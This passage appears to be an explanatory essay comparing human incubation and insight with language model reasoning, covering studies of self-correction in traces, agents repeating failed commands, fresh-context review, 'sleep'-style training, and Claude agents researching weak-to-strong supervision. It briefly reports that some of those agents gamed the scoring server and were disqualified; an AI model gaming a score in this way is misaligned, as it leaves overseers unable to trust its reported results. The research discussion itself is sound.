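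A second attempt might help even without the prompt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting off failed attempts by two Qwen models at various points and letting the models continue, with or without a short expression of doubt. With the doubt, about 15% of the failed attempts succeeded. Some also succeeded without it, but almost none did when the cut came 90% of the way through, where the doubt made the most difference.

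Writing "wait" can change what a language model writes next, because its next words depend on the words already there, but the word is still a poor sign of insight. Kim and colleagues found that when reasoning models expressed doubt without any visible error, the working they doubted was correct about three times in four. They also found that as few as 800 training examples could teach or remove the habit of expressing doubt.

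### Tests on larger models

The million-trace study is weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. Dropping a wrong approach helps only if the model can find a better one, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters often can't. The instructions for mathematics also limited each answer to 750 tokens (word fragments), which left little room to start again.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did check two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and again found lower accuracy after shifts in mathematics. For R1 it was 20%, compared with 54% without a shift. But R1 usually does far better than that on MATH-500, so the test conditions may have held it back. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often R1 shifted: at most 0.25% of traces in one place and about 5% in another.

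Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 400 rebus puzzles, which they chose because rebuses often require reinterpreting a clue. In their comparison, models had 0.53 aha moments per rebus but only 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. Mathematics tests like the one in the million-trace study may therefore give models little reason to change approach.

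The researchers divided each trace into steps and recorded the model's candidate answers, the evidence it was using, and how well the answers and evidence fit together. A substantive aha moment required an earlier state, an identifiable trigger, a revision of something central, and explicit evidence for the revision. They then scored whether the revision was an improvement and whether the model kept it.

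Revision helped more here than in the million-trace study. In the traces that showed both a first and a final answer, all eleven models' final answers were correct more often than their first ones. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23% of its wrong first answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong ones. However, the models dropped between 8% and 60% of the improved states they reached, with Doubao 2.1 Pro the worst at 653 of 1,084. Selection, which Poincaré considered the hard part, seems to be hard for these models too.

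Reasoning models also show something like fixation. When Guo and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning from the context, two Qwen models changed their wrong answers much more often, but reached the right answer only slightly more often.

These results depend on the text each company makes visible. The recorded traces averaged 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19,205 for Kimi K3, so the comparison between models is very uneven. Language models also did much of the labelling, and the test does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

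### What restructuring would look like in a trace

Suppose a model working on the matchstick problem III = III + III moves an upright stick between numerals, writes "wait", and tries a different upright. It has corrected itself, but it still treats the signs as fixed. If it then treats the plus sign as two movable sticks, it has restructured the problem, whether or not it writes "wait". The evidence for restructuring is a change in which parts of the problem the model treats as changeable, and a winning step that was not possible under its earlier description.

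The million-trace study used a broader standard for what counts as a shift. In one of its examples, a model starts solving a quadratic equation by completing the square, then switches to factoring, a new method for the same equation. Another example comes closer to restructuring. A model is asked how many pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 20. It first treats the question as one about orderings, then represents each pair as a row of 20 objects with a divider, which can go in 21 positions.

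A reasoning model may often have no clear first representation of the problem to compare a later one with. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The models most often began building a solution before they had represented the problem, whereas in successful attempts both models and people first identified its relevant features and constraints. Frequent changes of direction are also not a good sign in themselves. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists switching between lines of thought too early as a known failure of long traces.

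A stronger test would change the trace and measure how the change affects the model's success. Researchers could delete the passage that redescribes the problem, let the model continue many times, and count how often it still reaches the answer. If it succeeds just as often, the passage probably didn't contribute to the solution. They could also supply the new representation at the start, as Knoblich and colleagues did when they showed students equations with two equals signs. That should help on problems that need the new representation and make little difference on others. The puzzles would have to be new, because a model may remember the solution to a famous one.

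Even then, the visible text may not match the computation that produced it, and a model could restructure a problem without writing anything about it. Researchers could look for such restructuring directly in models with public weights by comparing internal activity on the same problem before and after the change, much as Becker and colleagues did with brain scans of people looking at hidden pictures.

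## Fresh contexts, interruptions and offline replay in language models

When Guo and colleagues deleted a model's earlier reasoning about a rebus, the model gave up its wrong answer more often. Similarly, one explanation of why breaks help people is that they forget a wrong approach. Two other explanations are that people come across useful cues by chance and that they keep working on the problem unconsciously. Researchers might imitate the first by inserting new text into the model's context, and the second by having the model process old material between tasks.

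### Why a model repeats a failed step

A language model is more likely to produce words that already appear in its context, even irrelevant ones, and each repetition makes another more likely. Part of this effect comes from induction heads, components of the network that match the latest words to an earlier place in the text and raise the probability of whatever came next there.

This copying is usually useful, for example to keep a character's name consistent throughout a story. It becomes a form of fixation when the text contains a mistake. For an agent, the mistake is often a failed command, which stays in the context with its error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether such a record makes a model less likely to repeat the command.

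The experiment used six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They had tasks in a simulated office, such as looking up a contact or writing a file, and Gumaan planted a wrong command in each, for example one with a required detail missing. The main measure, corrective gain, compares the probability *p* of the same wrong command before and after the failure:

gain = log *p*(command | context before the failure) − log *p*(command | context with the command and its error message).

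The gain was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.4, which means that the record made repetition more likely. A command consists of many tokens, and the odds of each token rose by a factor of about 2.8.

Gumaan also compared the probabilities of four possible commands: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed command's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The share after the failure ranged from 0.25 in a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.88 in the smallest model.

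A record of a failure contains both the wrong command and the information that it failed. To separate the effects of the two, Gumaan used a third version of the record, in which a neutral reply only acknowledged the command. The change from no record to the neutral record measures copying, which contributed 14.5 on average, or 83% of the increase. The change from the neutral reply to the error message measures the effect of the message's meaning, which contributed 2.8.

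In the office tasks, the meaning of the error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because the message names the same tool and details again. It should have made repetition less likely, since an error is a reason to try something else. In a second test, three models with up to 0.5 billion parameters repaired short programs. The error messages pushed these models slightly away from the failed program, but the tendency to copy it was far stronger.

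The split helps to explain which remedies worked. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands left the probability of repetition almost unchanged. Replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the command.

### Why an identical restart did not help

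If the presence of the failed command causes the harm, deleting it and starting again should help. Gumaan tried this with one model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which chose its own commands in 24 office tasks of up to six steps each.

| After a failure, the harness | Failed commands that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the command and error message | 31% | 42% |
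| Deleted both, so that the model started again | 80% | 33% |
| Replaced the command with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Kept the record but blocked exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

The model always chose the most probable next token. After a restart it had exactly the same context as before, so it produced the same command. With some randomness, it would sometimes have produced a different one.

The source of the mistakes matters too. In the first experiment, Gumaan had planted commands that the models were unlikely to choose, and deleting one would bring its share back down to 0.06. In the second, the mistakes were the model's own first choices, and deleting one restored the conditions that had made it the first choice. Vul and Pashler similarly found that a break helped people with word puzzles only when the experimenters had misdirected them first.

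Less repetition did not lead to better solutions either. Blocking exact repeats left the success rate at 42%. In one task, the model responded to the block by adding pieces of the error message to the failed command, which changed the command but not the approach.

It is unclear how far this applies to frontier agents. Within each model family, the larger model copied less. A straight-line projection suggests the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan does not treat the figure as a prediction. Zhanfu Yang's analysis of agents fixing real software bugs, which Gumaan discusses, suggests that failed attempts also cause problems outside toy tasks. Yang estimated that the error rate was about seven times as high when the context still contained a failed attempt, and recommended clearing it before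 trying again. That may be good advice for an agent whose choices vary from one attempt to the next.

### Reviewing work in a separate session

A fresh context might also help a model check its own work, because the conversation that produced the work may bias the review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose size Anthropic has not published. The model reviewed 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In the table, F1 combines the two percentages before it into one score.

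| Session and available text | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished piece only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, finished piece and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing only the finished piece in a new session worked better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), so a second review is probably better done in a new session. But the new session did not do significantly better than a single review in the same session (*p* = 0.26).

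Even the first comparison is uncertain. The reviews were in English in the new sessions but in Korean in the original session, which could have affected both the reviews and the scoring. Song also excluded one of the three runs of the single review, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results. With that run included, the new session would have looked significantly better than a single review.

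Song argues that calling this incubation would be a "category error". Nothing connects one session to the next, so a new session is the same whether it begins a second or a year later. The model cannot rest or think unconsciously in between, and any benefit has to come from removing the text that biases it. Song's evidence is that a second review in the same session did not help. But that review followed immediately, so the experiment did not test the effect of waiting.

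The argument is strong against rest and unconscious work as explanations, but weaker against forgetting, which holds that human breaks also help by removing misleading information. A better reason not to call this incubation is that the model was checking a finished piece rather than returning to an unsolved problem.

### Interruptions with a new subject

People on a break also come across new things, which may redirect their thinking. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, studied how new subjects affect base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The study used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters (the larger uses only 3 billion for each token), and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Each model had to continue a story from its first sentence for 4,500 tokens.

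Left alone, the models soon got stuck in loops. One text repeated "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens. A penalty on recently used words stopped many of these loops. Ono Filho also inserted a new opening at regular intervals, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," and the model continued as if the words were its own. Claude Opus 5 rated short passages from 0 to 10 for surprise, connection with the earlier text, and coherence.

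The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 0.45 for surprise without intervention, 1.60 with the penalty, and 3.02 with both the penalty and an interruption every 150 tokens. The interruptions worked because they introduced a new subject. Paragraph breaks had no detectable effect, and repeating the story's first sentence was no better than not interrupting. Interrupting at moments chosen by a monitoring program worked no better than interrupting at fixed intervals.

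The increase in surprise also did not require the earlier text to stay in the model's context. With interruptions every 300 tokens, surprise averaged 2.90 when the text stayed and 3.75 when Ono Filho erased everything except the first sentence. In a preregistered replication with ten new stories, interruptions again increased surprise, by 1.48 points over the penalty alone, and erasing the earlier text again gave higher scores.

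The AI judge's scores overstated the benefit of the interruptions. In an early version of the study, the judge rated the inserted sentences as if the model had written them. The insertions also came from a fixed list of four, and after each one the model tended to copy what it had written the last time that sentence appeared. With interruptions every 150 to 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the passages were mostly copies. The judge saw only the previous 600 tokens, so when the original was further back, a copy could seem both surprising and well connected. When only fresh text was counted, the gain in surprise from interrupting every 150 tokens fell slightly, from 1.42 to 1.19 points, but the gain in connection fell from 2.37 to 0.71.

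The third problem was that good passages did not make a good story. When the judge read whole texts, no condition averaged more than 2.5 out of 10 on any measure, and the interrupted stories read like a series of restarts.

A story has no correct answer, so Ono Filho also tried the 30-billion-parameter model on bin packing, where solutions can be scored. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the aim is to fit them into as few bins as possible. The model wrote short programs for choosing a bin. In one condition, every 300 tokens it received a different comment suggesting a new angle.

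Ono Filho reports that with these comments, the model wrote 9.2 valid programs per run instead of 2.0, and 5.1 different valid programs instead of 1.8. But the comments did not improve the best program. In every condition, at most one run in twenty beat best fit, a standard method that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. Erasing the earlier attempts before each new comment improved the best program slightly, but only to about the level of best fit.

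Breaks likewise help people more with listing ideas than with finding a solution. But an inserted sentence is only loosely comparable to a chance cue. In Seifert's account, a person recognises the cue as relevant to an earlier failure, whereas the story models continued from whatever came next, relevant or not. Their behaviour is closer to Segal's suggestion that a break only has to move attention away from the wrong approach.

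### Rewriting notes or changing weights

An AI agent can process past experience between tasks, as the sleeping brain does, in two ways. It can rewrite its stored notes, which leaves the model unchanged and helps only when the agent reads them again. Training on this experience can instead change the model's weights, which may affect its answers to questions that no note mentions.

Between sessions, Anthropic's "dreaming" feature for Claude agents uses a model to read an agent's stored memories and records of its past sessions, then write a new version of the memories. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it finds across sessions. This is more like a researcher tidying her lab notebook at the end of the week than like dreaming. She may well notice something that ten failed experiments have in common, but she does so by deliberately reading her notes.

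Repeated rewriting can also lose information. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compares repeated summarising with a form of training in which a model extracts facts from recent conversations, turns each fact into several practice conversations, and trains a small addition to its weights on them. After three rounds, the summaries retained 36.8% of the knowledge and the trained weights 80.4%. Better retention clearly helps an assistant that has to remember a user's preferences. The benefit is less clear for a stuck agent, which might do better if it forgot some of what it had tried.

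*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a second phase, also called dreaming, in which a model trains on material it has generated. This phase seems to help the model learn new facts. Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) report in *Discovery by Dreaming* that removing it lowered accuracy on one test from 46.2% to 36.2%. They take this as support for the idea that an offline phase has to produce something new instead of repeating what the model has already read, and they tested a version of that idea themselves.

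### Training on connections between fields

Zahn and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They gave some adapters additional training examples that connected material from different fields, then compared these with the other adapters on 326 questions. Another language model graded the answers.

The table shows how many percentage points the extra examples added to accuracy.

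| Base model | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +1.2 | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | +0.6 | −0.9 |

At rank 128, there was no detectable effect on any of the three models. These experiments could have missed a benefit of up to about 3 points on the smallest model and 5 on the larger ones. Extra practice on material from a single field had no detectable effect either.

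At rank 256, the 8-billion-parameter model improved in all five repetitions (*p* = 0.0055). When the researchers paired the material at random, the gain was only 1.7 points, which suggests that the connections mattered. The same adapters also gained 14.5 points on a school mathematics test, which needed no AI judge because its answers are exact.

But the two larger models did not improve at rank 256, and training the 70-billion-parameter model for longer made no difference. On the 8-billion model, the gain came after 141 training steps. After 170 steps it was 1.7 points and no longer significant, and after 282 it had disappeared. Among other small models at rank 256, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved in all nine comparisons, Mistral with 7 billion got worse in all nine, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion showed no consistent change. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and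 the training settings, although Zahn and colleagues call their principle "substrate-general".

It is also unclear what improved. By the paper's estimate, about 2 of the 5.6 points came from the adapters getting stuck in repetitive text less often. On the mathematics test, accuracy was lower overall at rank 256 than at rank 128, so the extra examples may have helped partly by limiting damage from the larger adapter. The biggest gain on the main test was in a category meant to require transfer between fields, but the paper's sample question from this category is a polite request for help that ends with the word "hi", and the model got it right by greeting the user.

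A second system in the same study works with notes, without changing the model's weights. Claude Sonnet reads findings from different fields side by side and looks for mechanisms they share. An AI judge accepted the connections for all five real pairs of fields, but for at most one of five scrambled pairs. However, it also accepted nearly all connections within a single field, so its verdicts don't show that combining fields helps. Zahn and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may have read about the historical discoveries they used as tests. These results don't establish that either system produced an idea new to science.

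Of the explanations proposed for human incubation, this most resembles replay that brings separate experiences together during sleep. The evidence that such replay leads to solutions is mixed in people too.

### Extra passes over recent text

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses "sleep" for a process that happens while a model is running. Some of the model's weights, called *fast weights*, change as it reads and keep a compressed record of the text. When the context is full, the model stops taking in new text and goes over the existing text several times, updating the fast weights on each pass. The fast weights still hold this processed record after the text is cleared, whereas the harness of a Claude agent can only clear or rewrite text.

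One of their tests uses Rule 110, which turns a row of ones and zeros into a new row. The model reads four rows of 24 digits and loses access to each row before it reads the next. It then has to give the first digit of each row after a given number of applications of the rule, without writing out any steps. A four-layer model that read each row only once got rapidly worse as the number of applications increased, although it had no more to remember. Extra passes helped, and across the tests they helped most on problems that needed the longest chains of reasoning. The model could, for example, work out the later rows during the "sleep" and store only the digits it would need.

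The extra passes are the closest machine counterpart to unconscious work, because they happen between reading and answering and produce no text. Unlike unconscious thought as Gilhooly describes it, they are most useful for long exact calculations. The model also had not tried a problem and failed, and its training had prepared it for the questions that would follow. It did more computation than the model it was compared with, so its advantage would not count as an incubation effect.

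The method also works on more ordinary text. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on web pages. These models kept the full text and used the extra passes to refine their internal record of it. On unfamiliar code, a model with one extra pass predicted the next token as well as an ordinary model that had read 2.1 times as much of the code. With three extra passes, it matched an ordinary model that had read 2.39 times as much. Before their first "sleep", however, these models predicted worse than the ordinary one. Training also took roughly two to four times as much computation, because the models had to learn how to use the passes.

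### Why waiting does nothing

The four human explanations of incubation correspond to these results as follows.

| Human explanation | Closest machine result | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the wrong approach | Removing a failed command (Gumaan) or the earlier conversation (Song) from the context | A model that restarts from the same text may make the same mistake |
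| Chance cues | Inserted subjects and comments (Ono Filho) | The model follows the new text whether or not it is relevant |
| Unconscious work | Extra passes over recent text (Lee and colleagues), and more loosely training on connections between fields (Zahn and colleagues) | Engineers schedule the processing, and it does not start from a failed attempt |
| Intermittent conscious work | None in an idle model | The harness would have to run the model on the problem again |

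Elapsed time does not appear in the table because it has no effect on an idle model. Nothing runs between requests, so the weights and the saved text are the same after a minute as after a month. If an agent does better after a pause, something else must have changed, such as its notes, its weights, the random choice of words or what it can find online. A person inevitably changes a little during a geological excursion, but to give a model an equivalent, someone has to decide what should be different when it returns to the problem.

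## Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision

A model that returns to a problem with exactly the same text can improve only by chance. Identical models working as a team have a similar difficulty because they tend to have the same ideas. Wen and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they had nine Claude agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which is training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels.

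### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model could learn to copy the mistakes, but it often does better than the small model because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and the labels only have to bring it out.

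In Wen and colleagues' main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Suppose the weak teacher is right about 60% of the pairs, and the strong student would be right about 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 64.6% after training on the teacher's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(64.6 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.23.

A PGR of 0.97 would take an accuracy of 79.4%. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative score.

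Judging chat replies was already a hard case for weak-to-strong training. When Burns and colleagues used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4 on ordinary language tasks, they typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when they added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for being confident. On chat preferences, plain training usually recovered only about 10%.

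### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family. These models are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each had its own computing environment, the researchers' code for the existing methods, and a shared forum for posting findings. The correct answers stayed on a separate server, which scored any predictions the agents submitted. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97.

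The agents' and researchers' scores are less comparable than they appear. The researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in about 110 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of very many attempts on the same test. Some agents gamed the score, and Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified those entries. The experiment is good evidence that the agents greatly improved on published methods for this task, but it does not show how they would compare with people who had the same freedom, time and number of attempts.

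### When agents choose their own directions

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents behind the 0.97 result a different research direction to start from, which they kept short and vague. One direction, which Clark quotes from the paper in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, a way of drawing out what a model knows without labels. A second team of nine got no directions.

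To compare the teams, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and changes to the loss function. They then calculated the entropy of the ideas that the agents were pursuing at each moment:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*. If nine agents work in nine different families, *H* is 3.17 bits. If six of them are trying self-training and three are filtering data, it is 0.92, and if all nine are in one family it is 0.

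Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions, as its agents converged on self-training and a few other families of methods. The team with directions kept trying a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic, the undirected team still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

The collapse resembles fixation in people. Nine copies of a model share the same strongest associations, so running more copies does little to widen the search. Chen, Tong and colleagues (*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026) measured this in groups of agents that discussed a topic and wrote research proposals. Going from three agents to seven raised the effective number of different proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups converged sooner when they communicated densely, and their early proposals were more varied when agents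 wrote first drafts alone. But communication cannot fully explain why Wen and colleagues' agents collapsed, because the directed team also shared its findings and did not collapse.

Assigned directions plausibly help, but the evidence comes from one team in each condition. The published confidence bands are calculated as if the agents were independent, although they read each other's posts. The directions may also have helped for a reason other than variety, since the people who wrote them may have included good hints. To separate the effects of hints and variety, one could give a third team nine different directions written by Claude, or nine that experts considered unpromising.

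Entropy also describes the team as a whole rather than individual agents. Nine agents that each stuck to a different family would get the highest possible score for nine agents. Assigned directions may therefore leave every agent as fixated as before and only prevent them from all fixating on the same thing. That may be enough for a team that needs one good method, but it is not evidence that any agent escaped an impasse. People supplied the different starting points, much as an experimenter supplies one by showing a solver an equation with two equals signs.

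### Workflows, prepared ideas and failed runs

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried a version in which agents had to follow a fixed cycle of proposing ideas, writing a plan, writing the code, running a quick test, training in full and analysing the results. These agents did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. Many ideas depend on an untested assumption, and the cycle pushed agents into full training without checking it. Agents without a workflow more often tested it first with a small experiment and dropped the idea if the assumption failed.

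Another version, which began with a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, did much worse than the one that began with a list of vague directions. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but did not work, and agents that had committed to them kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they could have redirected it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) offers a reason for this. It found that leading models of the time did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better.

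An agent that runs its own experiments can also find out why something failed. Wen and colleagues contrast this with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the ideas that score best. If a promising method scores terribly because the training became unstable, evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction, since it uses only the score. An agent can read the training log, lower the learning rate and run the method again.

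This skill is useful, but it is closer to troubleshooting than to insight, because the agent repairs a step without changing its description of the problem. According to the progress-monitoring account, people look for a different kind of move once they stop making progress. The skill works against that tendency, because a solver who always finds a reason to repair a failing approach may never leave it.

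These lessons come from many development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale, and the example of unstable training is illustrative, not a measured case. Evolutionary search can also work well. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models using a simple form of it clearly beat the baseline solutions. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of score did less well because the model settled on simple ideas that raised the average result but not the best one.

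The agents did better with a local copy of all the team's findings than when they had to search for them by keyword. This bears on chance cues, because browsing can turn up relevant findings that the agent would not have known to search for. Browsing is closer to Seifert's prepared-mind hypothesis than Ono Filho's inserted sentences were, because the agent browses with an unsolved problem in its context.

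### Taking apart the EM posterior method

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. These five do not include the method that reached 0.97. The two discussed below scored 0.78 and 0.75. For each, the question is whether its parts were already known and whether combining them changed how the problem was represented.

The EM posterior method treats the teacher's label as evidence about the right answer instead of as the answer. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. The method has four steps:

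1. Before any training, ask the strong model which reply is better, with several phrasings and with the replies in both orders.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of pairs, using clues such as its confidence and whether the strong model's answers agree with each other.
3. Combine the two opinions into a probability that each reply is really the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and recalculate the probabilities. Do this twice.

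The third step uses Bayes' rule. Let *π* be the probability, according to the untrained strong model, that reply A is better. Let *a* be the chance that the teacher picks A when A really is better, and *b* the chance that it picks A when B is better. If the teacher has picked A, then

P(A is better) = *πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*).

Suppose the strong model favours B, with *π* = 0.3, and the teacher is unreliable on pairs like this one, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4. The result is 0.21 / 0.49 = 0.43, so the new label slightly favours B, although the teacher chose A. If the teacher were reliable on such pairs, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the result would be 0.79 and the new label would favour A.

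All four steps have close precedents. Asking the strong model directly was one of the researchers' own baselines. Estimating unreliable judges' error rates without knowing the truth dates back to at least 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene used EM to estimate the error rates of doctors assessing patients. In machine learning, a "label model" combines several unreliable sources of labels in a similar way. Shin, Cooper and Sala had already used a label model as the weak teacher in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024).

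The research group EleutherAI had tried something like the fourth step. It used the trained student to relabel the data, trained a fresh student on the new labels, and repeated this once, but found no consistent gain. It had also described weak-to-strong training in Bayesian terms, with the student's existing knowledge as a prior.

The method represents the problem differently from plain training on weak labels. It estimates the true answer from two sources that both make mistakes, rather than simply learning from the teacher, so the learner can correct a label before training on it. But overall, the method is a skilful recombination of existing ideas. Statisticians have represented noisy labels this way for decades, and the agent applied their approach to a case it obviously fits. The most original part may be using the stability of the strong model's answers to predict when the teacher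 will be wrong.

### Taking apart "overlap density"

Wen and colleagues call some of the agents' ideas "alien", and their example is a method named overlap density. Shin and colleagues had already introduced that term in 2024 to explain why weak-to-strong training works.

A teacher might be able to tell when a reply is rude but not when it contains a factual error, while its student can recognise both. Some rude replies also contain errors, and the teacher correctly marks them as bad because they are rude. The student can learn from these examples that errors are bad too, and apply this to polite replies, whose errors the teacher misses. Shin and colleagues call examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern "overlapping", and found that students outperform their teachers by more when the data contain more of these examples.

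The agent's method scores every training example, keeps the best-scoring half while balancing the two possible labels, and trains the student on that half. The score is a weighted sum of four signals. Three use the strong model's internal representation of the example, a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in space.

| Signal | An example scores high if | Closest earlier version |
|---|---|---|
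| Predictability | A simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the example's position | EleutherAI filtered labels with the same kind of classifier |
| Agreement with neighbours | Nearby examples have the same label | EleutherAI also filtered labels by comparing neighbours |
| Density | Many other examples lie close by | A common way to avoid outliers |
| Moderate uncertainty | The teacher is fairly sure, ideally about 89% | Training only on confident labels, one of the researchers' baselines |

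EleutherAI had already used two of the four signals for the same purpose, on a very similar problem, with a teacher of the same size from the same Qwen series. It dropped the 10% of examples on which the classifier or the neighbours disagreed most with the teacher. The results were poor compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

To measure overlap, Shin and colleagues first find examples on which the teacher is unsure, which probably contain only the hard pattern, and then look among the rest for examples that resemble them. The agent's score does not make this comparison either. The agent may have taken the name from the 2024 paper or arrived at it independently.

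This method changes the representation less than EM posterior does. It judges a label by how well it fits the student model's internal representation of the data, as EleutherAI's filters did. Adding up each example's scores on several signals and keeping the top half is also a standard pattern, so "alien" seems the wrong word. The result is still surprising, because a similar method had failed. The agent discarded five times as much data as that method, added two signals, and could adjust the weights against a score. The datasets and the student model were also different, so it is unclear which of these changes mattered.

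*TasteVal*, a later benchmark (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), divides solutions to machine-learning problems into tuned (an existing recipe with new settings), composed (published parts in a new arrangement), modified (at least one part structurally changed) and invented (at least one part with no precedent). By this classification, overlap density is composed, and EM posterior is composed or at most modified. None of the 540 solutions by 18 models counted as invented. Neither did any of the human experts' solutions to the same problems, of which 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Recombining existing methods is the normal way for both people and agents to make progress on problems like this within a few days.

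### Mathematics, code and a production model

A method that an agent has tuned on one test may have adapted to that test's quirks. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' best methods on the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics. On code it scored 0.47, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

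This is better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks. But the teacher and student were still the same two small models. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but the paper identifies the method as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The best method therefore remains untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet knew, because they asked only for a one-word choice between A and B and the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the earlier example, the teacher picked A, but the strong model's preference shifted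 the corrected label towards B. If the strong model had had no preference (*π* = 0.5), Bayes' rule would have given 0.64, still in favour of the teacher's choice.

### Can diversity replace research taste?

People who doubt that AI can do research often say it lacks taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, a sufficiently diverse set of attempts might substitute for it.

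When experiments are cheap, many attempts can make up for weaker research taste. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). A researcher whose taste raises the chance to 5% per idea needs only 20 attempts to do about as well. At two hours per attempt and $22 an hour, the 80 extra attempts would cost about $3,500. They would be unaffordable if each took a group of people three months. The calculation also assumes that ideas fail independently, but 100 variations on self-training may all fail for the same reason. Extra attempts therefore help less if the agents converge on similar ideas (entropy collapse).

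Other studies link diversity to better results. In *FML-bench* (2025), among agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to do better. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a similar finding by Audran-Reiss and co-workers on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. Neither result shows that variety alone caused the improvement, since a better-designed agent might both explore more widely and run its experiments better.

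In the weak-to-strong experiment, however, people had already exercised a good deal of taste in choosing the problem, the measure and the nine directions. Clark considers the directions the main thing people still contributed, and asks when machines will be able to propose good ones themselves. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a similar division of labour for product ideas. When a person chose the problem and an AI found the solution, the ideas were among the most varied, though people working without AI produced even more varied ones.

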